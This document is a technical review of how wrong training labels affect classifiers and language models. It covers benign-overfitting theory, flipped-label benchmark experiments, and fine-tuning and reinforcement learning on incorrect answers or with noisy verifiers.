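A model interpolates when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Theorists call this overfitting benign if, as the amount of data grows, the model's error still approaches the lowest possible level, tempered if it settles at a higher level that depends on the noise, and catastrophic if predictions become no better than guessing. Copying the nearest neighbour's label is a tempered case, because the error stays at η however many examples there are. In a benign case, the model fits each wrong label with an exception so narrow that it affects almost no new patients.

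Interpolation alone does not determine which outcome occurs. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies networks whose parameters are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the training data. It proves that if a small network could represent the truth, the error of a large one is at most proportional to the share of corrupted labels times the network's width, ignoring constants and logarithms. This holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. The guarantee is weak for wide networks because the product can exceed 1, the highest possible error rate. With a width of 100 and 2% of labels corrupted, for example, the product is 2.

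Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a condition that separates benign from harmful overfitting. In their model, each image has two patches. One contains a fixed signal pattern μ, with a plus or minus sign that gives the true class, and the other contains random background with d dimensions and variance σ² in each. Random flips then corrupt a share η of the labels. A network can fit the training labels by learning the signal, by memorising each image's background, or by some mixture of the two. The outcome depends on the ratio

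n‖μ‖⁴ / (σ⁴d),

where n is the number of training images and ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal. Above one constant, the error on new examples with equally noisy labels is at most η plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the ratio grows. Since even a perfect classifier disagrees with a share η of such labels, this is nearly optimal. Below another constant, the error is at least η + 0.1.

A rough derivation of the ratio uses a learner that adds up its training images, each multiplied by its label. When the learner compares a new image with that sum, the signals reinforce one another and contribute about n‖μ‖². The backgrounds largely cancel because they are unrelated, leaving a random remainder of about σ²√(nd). Dividing the signal's contribution by this remainder and squaring the result gives the ratio. Flips multiply the signal's contribution by 1 − 2η, which makes little difference when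 η is small.

This explains why the flip rate does not appear in the condition. Two datasets can each have 5% of their labels wrong and fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one has a weaker signal or fewer images. Signal strength enters the condition as a fourth power, so a signal half as strong requires 16 times as many images. The theorem does require η to be below a small constant, which Kou and colleagues do not specify.

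Below the threshold, the main problem may be the weak signal rather than the flips. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar network with a weak signal and perfectly correct labels. Ordinary training fitted the background and gave a test error of at least 24%. Randomly flipping a few labels afresh at every training step reduced the error to nearly zero, because the network could no longer settle on a fixed answer for each background. Permanently wrong labels don't have this benefit, because they stay the same at every step and the network can memorise them.

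Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, show a similar transition in theory. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, analysed a two-layer version trained on randomly flipped labels. Their signal-to-noise ratio is ‖μ‖/(σ√d), the strength of the signal relative to the typical size of the background. Overfitting is benign if the number of examples times the square of this ratio is large enough. The network then learns the signal in the middle stage of training, and its error finally converges to a value close to the flip rate. If the product is too small, the network learns the background in that stage instead, and its test loss ends up high. Here, halving the signal strength requires only four times as many examples.

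The evidence for the harmful case is weaker than it sounds. The proven lower bound on the transformer's loss is 0.483 with clean labels and rises to 0.721 at a flip rate of 50%, while a model that always predicts a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693. The bound therefore does not show that the transformer does worse than guessing at low flip rates. The printed definition of the data also ties the signal to the recorded label instead of the true one, probably by mistake. Under that definition, a flip would change the signal along with the label, so no label would really be wrong.

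### When the model is only slightly too large

Many proofs of benign overfitting assume that a model has far more parameters than training examples. Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, examined the more realistic case in which the two numbers grow in proportion. ImageNet has about a million training images, and the networks they consider have about ten million parameters. They analysed a linear classifier on two overlapping clouds of points, with a fixed number r of parameters per example. When the labels are clean, fitting all of them is benign, and the error disappears as the data grow. But when some labels are flipped, fitting them all leaves an error that more data cannot remove while r stays fixed. Stopping training early avoids this remaining error.

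A large model can fit each wrong label with little effect on its other predictions, while a smaller one has to change its general rule to fit them all. Wen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 20% of the labels flipped. They trained networks of increasing width for 200 passes through the data. The best accuracy during training was nearly the same at every width, but the final accuracy was higher in the wider networks. Extra width therefore reduced the harm from fitting wrong labels, but helped little if training stopped when accuracy peaked.

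The theorem says little about low flip rates, however. It guarantees that the remaining error is at least the smaller of 2.3% and

(η / cr) × e^(−cr/η),

where c is an unspecified constant. If cr equals 1, the guaranteed error is 2.3% at a flip rate of 40%, about 0.0005% at 10% and practically zero at 2%. The actual error may be much larger, but the proof establishes only that it never disappears.

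### Corrections that add noise of their own

If a developer knows how often each class is mislabelled, a standard correction adjusts the training penalty so that, on average, it equals the penalty on correct labels. Suppose 30% of ill patients are labelled healthy and 40% of healthy patients are labelled ill. For a linear classifier with a squared penalty, the correction amounts to replacing each "ill" label, normally +1, with +3, and each "healthy" label, normally −1, with about −3.67. The labels of truly ill patients then average 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3.67 = 1, and those of healthy patients average −1, which are the correct values.

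The larger replacement labels also give each wrong label more influence on the classifier. With far more examples than features, the added variation averages out and the classifier performs like one trained on correct labels. El Firdoussi and Seddik (2024), in *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that this no longer holds when the numbers of examples and features are comparable. The average score for each class is still right, but scores vary more from patient to patient, so more of them fall on the wrong side of zero. They therefore chose the replacement labels to maximise predicted accuracy instead of making the average score correct.

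They compared the methods on Amazon reviews, with 1,600 training examples and 400 features. In all the tests, 40% of the examples in the smaller class had wrong labels. The results for book reviews were:

| Larger class mislabelled | No correction | Standard correction | Tuned correction | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 76.4% | 78.8% |
| 40% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 78.8% |
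| 50% | 55.4% | 59.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |

The standard correction did slightly worse than no correction at a flip rate of 30% and better at 50%, and three other product categories showed the same pattern. At 40% both classes have the same error rate, so the correction multiplies every label by the same number and has almost no effect. Where the correction did harm in these tests, it lowered performance by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, although El Firdoussi and Seddik describe its failure in high dimensions as dramatic. Between 33% and 47% of all labels were wrong, so the results are not direct evidence about datasets with a few per cent of errors. They are still relevant to medicine because some studies, particularly genetic ones, may have more features than patients.

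### What the idealised models leave out

Most of these theorems contain constants that the papers do not calculate, so a hospital can't use them to work out which side of a threshold its data are on. Some of the conditions are also extreme. Kou and colleagues require more background dimensions than the square of the number of images, which means over 100 million dimensions for 10,000 images.

In the signal-and-background models, every patient with a disease shows the same pattern, but real diseases have common and rare forms. If 200 of 10,000 patients have a rare form with its own pattern, only those 200 examples help the network learn it. The same model could therefore be safely above the threshold for the common form and below it for the rare one, and its overall accuracy would hardly show the failure on the rare form.

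The flips in these models are also independent of the image. If doctors tend to mislabel scans with a particular appearance, that appearance predicts the recorded label, and a wider network would learn this pattern as well.

Finally, the theorems apply to two-layer networks that start from random parameters and see equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Developers of medical models often start from a network already trained on other images, which may make the useful signal easier to find. Their positive cases may also be scarce, and the theorems do not cover the heavy damage that a few flipped labels can do to a rare class.

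## Experiments that flip labels in benchmark data

To test the theory, researchers can take a dataset whose labels they trust, flip a known share of the training labels, train a model and score it on a clean test set. Repeating this at several flip rates produces a noise curve, which plots accuracy against η. Because the researchers know which labels they flipped, they can also check whether the model predicts the true class of a mislabelled example or repeats the wrong label.

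Most of these experiments use public benchmark datasets such as CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

### Adding wrong labels to correct ones

Much of the belief that deep networks tolerate heavy label noise comes from Rolnick, Veit and colleagues' 2017 paper, *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correct label and added a number of randomly labelled images for each one.

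| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Share of all labels that are right | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 11% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 17% | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

Some random labels are correct by chance. When 100 random labels are added for each correct label in MNIST, about ten of them are also correct. That makes about 11 of every 101 labels correct, while each wrong digit gets about ten. The flip rate is therefore 89.1%, just below the tipping point of 90% for ten classes.

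Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing any correct ones. In a hospital dataset of fixed size, every wrong label replaces a correct one, and they found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding wrong ones. The network also needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. The whole dataset, including the random labels, therefore had to grow 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000 labels.

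This is close to what the theory predicts. With α random labels per correct one, the differences between the class probabilities shrink to 1/(1 + α) of their original size, which is 1/11 for ten random labels and 1/51 for 50. If the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of that factor, as it does for two classes, going from ten to 50 random labels should increase it about 21-fold. The networks tolerated so much noise because they had a very large amount of data, but clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones.

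Rolnick and colleagues used each image many times to get enough data, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. A network cannot memorise contradictory labels for the same image, but it can memorise a single wrong label, and most mislabelled patients have only one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with new images for the random labels, starting from 2,500 correct labels, and found essentially no difference. MNIST has too few images to run this check with 100 random labels per correct one.

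The researchers attribute the networks' resistance to label noise partly to averaging. Training adjusts a network's parameters after each batch of examples, 128 in most of these experiments. Within a batch, the effects of random labels roughly cancel out, while those of correct labels add up. Larger batches gave better accuracy on noisy data. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

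### Early learning and later memorisation

How much noise a network tolerates also depends on when training stops. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST with symmetric noise. They trained ten networks at each flip rate, each for 200 epochs, or passes through the data.

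On the noisy data, test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. At epoch 5, the networks still predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled training images at a flip rate of 20%, and for 83% at a flip rate of 80%. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12. By epochs 18 to 23 the networks repeated half of the wrong labels, and by epoch 200 they repeated 96% to 98% of them. Test accuracy fell as memorisation rose:

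| Flip rate | Share of training labels that are right | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 40% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At the network's best epoch, accuracy stays nearly flat as the flip rate rises and drops only at high rates, much as it would for a vote among many neighbours. After 200 epochs, accuracy falls almost in step with the share of correct labels, more like that of a learner that copies a single neighbour. A researcher who stopped early would therefore report that 60% noise lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, while one who trained the same network on the same data for 200 epochs would report a loss of more than 55 points.

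The best accuracy is somewhat optimistic because it relies on the clean test labels to choose the epoch. However, a developer can get close to it without clean labels. When Baygorrea and Gomes chose the epoch by accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with equally noisy labels, they lost less than half a point at flip rates up to 60% and two points at 80%.

Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues explain in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* why a model learns the correct pattern before it fits the wrong labels. Each training example pushes the model's parameters towards its label, with a force that depends on the gap between the label and the model's current prediction. Suppose 20 of 100 examples in two classes have wrong labels, and the untrained model gives each class a probability of 50%. Every gap is then 0.5, so the correct labels push with a total force of 40 and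 the wrong ones with 10, and the model learns the correct pattern. Once it gives the true class a probability of 90%, the 80 correct labels have gaps of 0.1 and a total force of 8, while the 20 wrong labels have gaps of 0.9 and a total force of 18. A model with enough parameters then starts to fit the wrong labels by using details specific to each example.

Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a simple linear model when there are almost as many features as examples. They also observed it in a large image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. Some robust training methods use the early phase.

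The early phase is less reliable if the errors follow a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes also changed 40% of the labels of each digit to the next digit, so that every mislabelled 3 was recorded as a 4. After one epoch, the network already predicted the recorded wrong digit for 21% of the mislabelled images. It had learned to call many images the next digit, whether or not their own label was wrong, so hardly any of these predictions came from memorisation.

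### The same flip rate in different models

The harm from wrong labels also depends on the size of the network. Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, trained networks of increasing width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As width increased, test error first fell, then rose to a peak and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak was higher when more labels were wrong. A study that used a network near the peak would therefore find much more harm than one that used a much wider network. Even without added noise, the MNIST networks showed a small peak, which Umar and colleagues attribute to errors in the original labels.

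They also compared which images the hidden layers represented similarly, to find where in the networks the damage occurred. In very wide networks trained with moderate noise, the hidden layers' features were almost as informative as those learned from correct labels. The damage was mainly in the last layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. Refitting only that layer on a small set of checked labels might therefore undo much of the harm.

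*Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026) compared different types of model at classifying short pieces of DNA as coming from an adenovirus, the original SARS virus or the virus that causes COVID-19. The training set contained 5,869 simulated DNA fragments, and the researchers randomly changed the labels of 5% to 95% of them. The number of test fragments that a decision tree assigned to each virus hardly changed at any rate of mislabelling. For a random forest, which combines many trees, the numbers began to diverge at about 75%. A neural network was erratic at much lower rates. It stopped predicting the original SARS virus and swung between the other two.

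These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem because they count predictions and do not measure accuracy. The test set had 2,000 fragments from each virus, so a model could assign every fragment to the wrong virus and still produce the right totals. With three classes and evenly spread errors, the tipping point is 67% mislabelled, and beyond it a good learner should be wrong most of the time. Another of Karr and Ruane's experiments, which combined mislabelling with a few changes to the DNA, suggests that individual predictions did change. The tree and the forest agreed on 4,549 of the 6,000 test fragments when about 5% of the training fragments were mislabelled, but on only 2,410 when about 81% were, little more than the 2,000 expected by chance. The neural network had only one neuron in each hidden layer, so its instability may reveal little about modern networks.

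The same paper reports that accuracy collapsed sharply when 75% of the DNA letters were changed and the labels were left alone. DNA has four letters, so replacing 75% of the letters in a sequence, each with one of the other three at random, makes all four equally likely at every position and erases the original sequence.

### Errors that favour one wrong answer

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared symmetric noise with "confusable-pair" noise, which replaces a label with the wrong option that classifiers trained on the original labels rated most probable. They used a pre-trained text classifier that reads a message and chooses from a list of options, such as the department that should handle a support request. They also trained a simpler model, a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and letter sequences. A language model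 had written and labelled the 2,818 training messages and 1,065 test messages.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost by the pre-trained classifier | Accuracy lost by the simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, symmetric | 0.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20%, symmetric | 3.4 points | 6.9 points |
| 40%, symmetric | 8.7 points | 19.5 points |
| 20%, confusable pairs | 7.4 points | 10.1 points |
| 40%, confusable pairs | not run | 35.1 points |

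With the original labels, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 86.9% and 85.9%, but this did not mean they would tolerate noise equally well. At a flip rate of 20%, confusable-pair noise reduced the pre-trained classifier's accuracy by more than twice as much as symmetric noise did.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. In a question with 12 options, flipping 20% of the labels symmetrically gives each wrong option 1.8% of the labels, so the correct option leads each of them by 78 percentage points. If all the errors go to one wrong option, the lead over it shrinks to 60 points. That option is also the one that most resembles the correct answer, and the study can't separate the two effects. Khan and Misri chose the pairs by examining predictions on the test messages, which may have exaggerated the difference. Each result for the pre-trained classifier comes from a single run. The run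 with 10% noise is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points, so it does not show that noise at that level is harmless.

Rolnick and colleagues had found that the pattern of errors mattered much less. On MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for every correct one, concentrating the errors on particular wrong digits made little difference until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. One likely reason for the discrepancy is the amount of data. MNIST has thousands of images per digit, enough for a network to learn the correct label even when it is only slightly more common than the next. Khan and Misri had an average of 78 messages per answer option, and when they halved their dataset, the drop in performance from 20% symmetric noise grew from 3.4 to 5.6 points.

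The full set with 20% symmetric noise gave about the same accuracy as an estimated 1,098 clean messages, or 39% of its size, close to the 36% that the two-class theory predicts. With confusable-pair noise, it matched only about 455 clean messages, or 16%. These figures are rough because they depend on single runs and a fitted curve.

The noise also affected calibration, even when accuracy hardly changed. With the original labels, the pre-trained classifier's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 10% symmetric noise it was 4.6 points below, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. Some of this shift may come from the final training step, which adjusted confidence using labels that were also partly wrong.

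### Errors on unusual examples

*How Does Label Noise Affect the Learning Curves of Graph Neural Networks?* (Markov, 2026) tested feature-dependent noise on networks that classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. To create the noise, Markov mostly picked papers that were unlike the average paper in their class, and gave each the label of the most similar other class. The study used two citation graphs, Cora and Pubmed, and two graphs of linked Wikipedia pages, with 20 runs for each condition. It measured performance by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged over the classes. A perfect score is 1. At a flip rate of 30%, the scores on the citation graphs were:

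| Graph and number of labels | Clean labels | Symmetric noise | Feature-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 40 | 0.549 | 0.442 | 0.304 |
| Cora, 640 | 0.832 | 0.738 | 0.720 |
| Pubmed, 40 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.442 |
| Pubmed, 1,280 | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.722 |

Feature-dependent noise did the most harm on all four graphs at flip rates of 30% and 50%. With only 40 labels on Cora, it caused more than twice the loss that symmetric noise did.

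Markov concludes that noise lowers the slope of the learning curve as well as its level, so the gap between models trained on clean and noisy labels widens as the number of labels grows. This is clear for cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the true class a low probability. The F1 scores in the table show the opposite. With symmetric noise, the gap shrinks from 0.107 to 0.094 on Cora and from 0.148 to 0.058 on Pubmed.

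Both results fit the theory. With enough data, a model trained on labels with symmetric noise below the tipping point chooses the same classes as it would with clean labels, but its probabilities stay miscalibrated. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a network that learns them perfectly gives the true class a probability of only 0.7, even for a clear-cut paper. Its cross-entropy stays at about 0.36 however many such labels it is trained on, whereas the cross-entropy of a network trained on clean labels can keep falling.

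Label noise can also lower a model's score only slightly because the score was already low with clean labels. On one of the Wikipedia graphs, F1 was 0.228 with clean labels and 0.204 with half of them flipped.

Unlike Markov's artificial errors, some naturally occurring errors did less harm than symmetric noise. In *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, Jiang and Yang (2020) describe an experiment at Google in which researchers searched the web for images by class name, such as "ladybug", and had three to five people check each result. They then replaced up to 80% of the images in two benchmark datasets with search results that did not match their labels. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of car photographs, a network reached 66% accuracy when trained with 60% web noise, but only 9% with 60% synthetic noise.

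The web errors were probably milder because the wrong images resembled the right ones and often belonged to none of the dataset's classes. A search for "ladybug" might return a fly, but if the dataset has no class for flies, the error does not interfere with learning another class. A photograph of one car model labelled as another gives the network false information about both. Rolnick and colleagues similarly found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only half as much when the randomly labelled images came from a different collection as when they came from CIFAR-10 itself.

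Jiang and Yang also report that networks trained on web noise may not learn the correct pattern first, at least when the classes are as similar as car models. An error that resembles the true class fits the general pattern well enough for a network to learn it along with the correct examples, so stopping training early might bring little benefit.

### What injected noise can and cannot show

Because only the labels change, these experiments can show that wrong labels caused a loss of accuracy. They also work well for comparing models, training times and amounts of data under the same noise. They cannot predict how much harm real errors would do at the same flip rate, because symmetric noise can be more or less harmful than other kinds of error. Feature-dependent errors did more damage on the graphs, and the web errors did less on the car photographs.

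More plausible artificial errors help only if they match the real ones. Khan and Misri checked this by having a second language model label their test messages. Its labels differed from 3.5% of the original ones. Where the new label was a different option from a list, it was the one used for confusable-pair noise in 16 of 33 cases (48%), compared with 27% expected by chance. Neither symmetric nor confusable-pair noise described these differences well, and human errors may follow yet another pattern.

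Many experiments also tune training with information that a hospital may not have. Rolnick and colleagues selected the best learning rate for each noise level, and Markov used correctly labelled examples to decide when to stop training. A hospital without checked labels would have to make these choices using noisy ones. On MNIST, 1,000 noisy labels were enough to choose a good stopping time, but their errors were random. If a hospital's validation labels repeat the systematic mistakes in its training labels, a model that has learned those mistakes will score better on them than one that has not.

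## Experiments with language models trained on wrong answers

Language models learn from recorded answers in two ways, and wrong answers do different damage in each. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer gives an already trained model example questions and answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers word by word. Training on a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give that answer, just as training on a wrong label makes an image classifier more likely to predict that label.

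In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts, often 8 or 16 per question. A checking program, called a verifier, gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the recorded one and 0 if it does not. GRPO, the most popular algorithm, then calculates

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

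Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight attempts match the recorded answer, each of the two has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six has −0.58. If none match, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong recorded answer can therefore mislead the model only if the model sometimes produces it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such answers active and those the model never produces inactive. The verifier can also make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unfamiliar form.

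### Fine-tuning on mixtures of right and wrong answers

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on questions about coding, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% had wrong answers. The errors were obvious in some sets and subtle in others. A language model graded each fine-tuned model's answers to 100 new questions in its field, on a five-step scale from excellent to dangerous.

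These are the results for obvious errors. Each cell gives the number of excellent answers, then the number of poor or dangerous ones.

| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24 / 4 | 89 / 0 | 92 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| 10% | 20 / 3 | 16 / 0 | 42 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| 25% | 17 / 5 | 14 / 0 | 44 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| 50% | 18 / 10 | 17 / 10 | 32 / 9 | 6 / 8 |
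| 75% | 11 / 29 | 6 / 57 | 14 / 55 | 5 / 41 |
| 90% | 8 / 49 | 2 / 84 | 8 / 75 | 0 / 90 |

When 10% of the training answers were wrong, the number of excellent answers had already dropped from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. But most of the remaining answers were still good, and none in finance, health or law was poor or dangerous.

The wrong answers may not have caused this drop. Ouyang and colleagues plot the untuned GPT-4o as the model with 100% correct data, but they did not fine-tune any model on correct answers alone. If the wrong answers had caused the drop, raising their share from 10% to 50% should have done more harm, but the number of excellent answers in finance went from 16 to 17. Fine-tuning itself may have lowered the grades, for instance by teaching GPT-4o a plainer style of answer.

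Bad answers became more common once fewer than half the examples were correct, and this is better evidence because it compares tuned models with one another. In health, the number of poor or dangerous answers rose from 9 when 50% of the data was wrong to 55 when 75% was wrong. One model trained mostly on subtle errors attributed a drooping eyelid to muscle fatigue and advised against seeing a doctor unless it became painful. The pattern resembles a tipping point, since the tuned models always gave their most probable answer.

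On questions unrelated to finance, the finance model trained with 90% obvious errors gave harmful answers 22.5% of the time. The rate was 9.5% with 75% errors and zero with 50% or fewer. The coding models gave no harmful answers on this test at any error rate.

The samples are too small to rule out modest harm at low error rates. Even if none of 100 answers is bad, the true rate could still be about 3%. For subtle errors in finance and health, the published counts cover only about 50 answers per model. The paper's abstract describes the effect of 10–25% incorrect data on performance as dramatic, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. The counts of bad answers support the results section.

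### Were the wrong answers really wrong?

Early reports suggested that reinforcement learning could tolerate almost any amount of noise. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) describes two of these reports, both from 2025. Shao and colleagues trained a model on maths answers that were supposedly all wrong. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, was within 5% of the accuracy of the same model trained on correct answers. Lv and colleagues reported large gains even when they flipped up to 40% of the rewards at random.

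Shao and colleagues took their wrong answers from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model. When Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers, they found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the verifier failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and GPT-5 compare the supposedly wrong answers with the list. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems.

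The researchers found no mistakes by the GPT-5 judge in a final manual check of 100 examples, but the filter may still have missed some correct answers. If only 16.4% of the original answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. Any correct answers left in the data would make the measured harm too small.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the filtered set and compared it with the same model trained on correct answers. Accuracy with the filtered set was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on problems from the AIME maths competition and 8.5% lower on problems from the AMC competition. When they mixed right and wrong answers, the average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5% at 10% noise to 9.8% at 100%. The drop at 10% is hard to distinguish from chance with so few test questions, but the steady decline at higher rates is more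 convincing.

The model trained only on wrong answers still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt per question. But rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box worked as well or better. The model had apparently learned from the wrong answers how to present a solution rather than how to find one. When the models had several attempts per question, the untrained model solved more problems. The apparent success of training on wrong answers therefore depends partly on whether researchers compare the result with the untrained model or with one trained on correct answers.

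Random answers did much more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7–27.8% below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because the model's answers should rarely match a random number, so it should learn little from them. One possible reason is that GRPO gives rare matches a large weight. If one attempt in 16 matches, its advantage is 3.9, so an accidental match can strongly reinforce bad reasoning.

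Correct answers hidden in the data probably explain only part of the difference from Shao and colleagues' result. If the loss grows linearly as noise rises from 10% to 100%, making 16.4% of the answers correct would reduce the loss from 9.8% to about 8.3%, still well above 5%.

Zhu and Kang also studied real mistakes in BIRD, a dataset for training models to translate questions into database queries. They sampled 600 examples and found errors in 372 (62%). They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected examples. On a test set with checked answers, the models had 5.7–12.1% lower accuracy when trained on the original examples. This is strong evidence that real errors matter, but it comes from a dataset in which most examples were wrong.

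### The same noise in different models

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested the Qwen and Llama model families on maths, science and graph puzzles. They generally used 2,048 training problems and kept only those that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. To create a wrong answer, they had the model attempt a problem 96 times and recorded its most common incorrect result. These were active errors, because the model already tended to make them.

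In most settings, models trained with up to 30% wrong answers performed about as well as models trained on clean data. At higher noise levels, results varied by model and task. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science with up to 70% wrong answers, but Llama models got worse in those subjects starting at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles. In maths, Llama's training rewards were nearly the same at every noise level, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

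Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned beforehand. The Qwen maths models had been trained on an additional trillion words and word fragments of mathematical text. When trained on only eight correctly labelled maths problems, one Qwen maths model kept improving its training reward for 302 steps, while a Llama model levelled off after 55. Llama also more often gave correct answers that its reasoning did not support, which suggests that it was memorising.

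They tested this explanation by training a Llama model on more maths text and then fine-tuning it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This model improved during reinforcement learning with 70% wrong answers, while the standard instruction-tuned Llama did not. Developers can therefore change a model's tolerance of noise, which depends partly on its earlier training.

The true noise rates in these experiments may have been lower than the stated ones. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if their verifier rejected it, and they describe no further check for correct answers among those rejected. If 16.4% of the rejected answers were correct, as in Shao and colleagues' data, a stated noise rate of 30% would actually be 25%, and 70% would be 59%. The share of correct answers among those rejected could also be higher, since an answer that a model gives often is more likely to be right.

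### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for learning from an unreliable verifier. Let m be the share of correct attempts it rejects and f the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of 1 − m and a wrong one earns f. The difference is

J = 1 − m − f.

This is the same quantity that determines whether class-dependent noise preserves the order of patients. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, GRPO changes p at a rate of

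−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η here is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. When J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear. At zero there is no systematic change, and below zero wrong answers take over. Noise with a positive J affects only the speed. For example, if a model is right half the time and the verifier makes both kinds of mistake at a rate of 25%, J is 0.5 and learning proceeds at half the normal speed.

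The formula also implies that a model can't learn a question it never answers correctly. When p is 1, the rate of change is zero even with a perfect verifier.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems and flipped the verifier's decisions at random, separately for each attempt. The accuracies are averages over five runs, measured on 594 other problems:

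| J | Correct attempts rejected (m) | Wrong attempts accepted (f) | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory, with almost no improvement at zero and a collapse below it. The runs ended after 1,410 steps with a clear gap between noisy and clean training, so the experiment does not show that noisy training eventually catches up. The collapse at −0.1 is surprisingly large compared with the small gains at 0.3. A limit on answer length may partly explain it, since attempts that exceeded the limit got no reward even if they were heading towards a correct answer.

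### Fixed errors and fresh errors

The verifier in this experiment made random errors, so it could reject a correct answer once and reward the same answer later. When a dataset records a wrong answer to a question, however, the verifier rejects every correct attempt at that question and accepts every attempt that gives the recorded answer. For that question, J is zero if the model never gives the recorded answer and negative if it does. A dataset with 10% wrong answers can therefore have a positive average J while training the model in the wrong direction on a tenth of its questions.

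What the model learns from the other questions may outweigh this. Yang and colleagues prove a condition for it, assuming that the model initially finds the right answer more probable than the wrong recorded one. Let γ measure how much learning the right answer to one question helps with another. If right and wrong answers produce advantages of equal average size, the correct answers prevail early in training as long as the share of wrong ones is below

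γ / (1 + γ).

This limit is 50% when γ is 1 and 20% when γ is 0.25. This dependence on γ could help explain why Qwen tolerated more noise in maths than on graph puzzles, if its maths training had made what it learned from one problem more useful for the next.

Yang and colleagues also compared active with inactive errors by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. For inactive errors, they replaced the correct answer with text the model was unlikely to write. For active errors, they used wrong answers the model had just produced. Before training, the model's average score on six maths tests was 24.8.

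| Share of wrong answers | Score with inactive errors | Score with active errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
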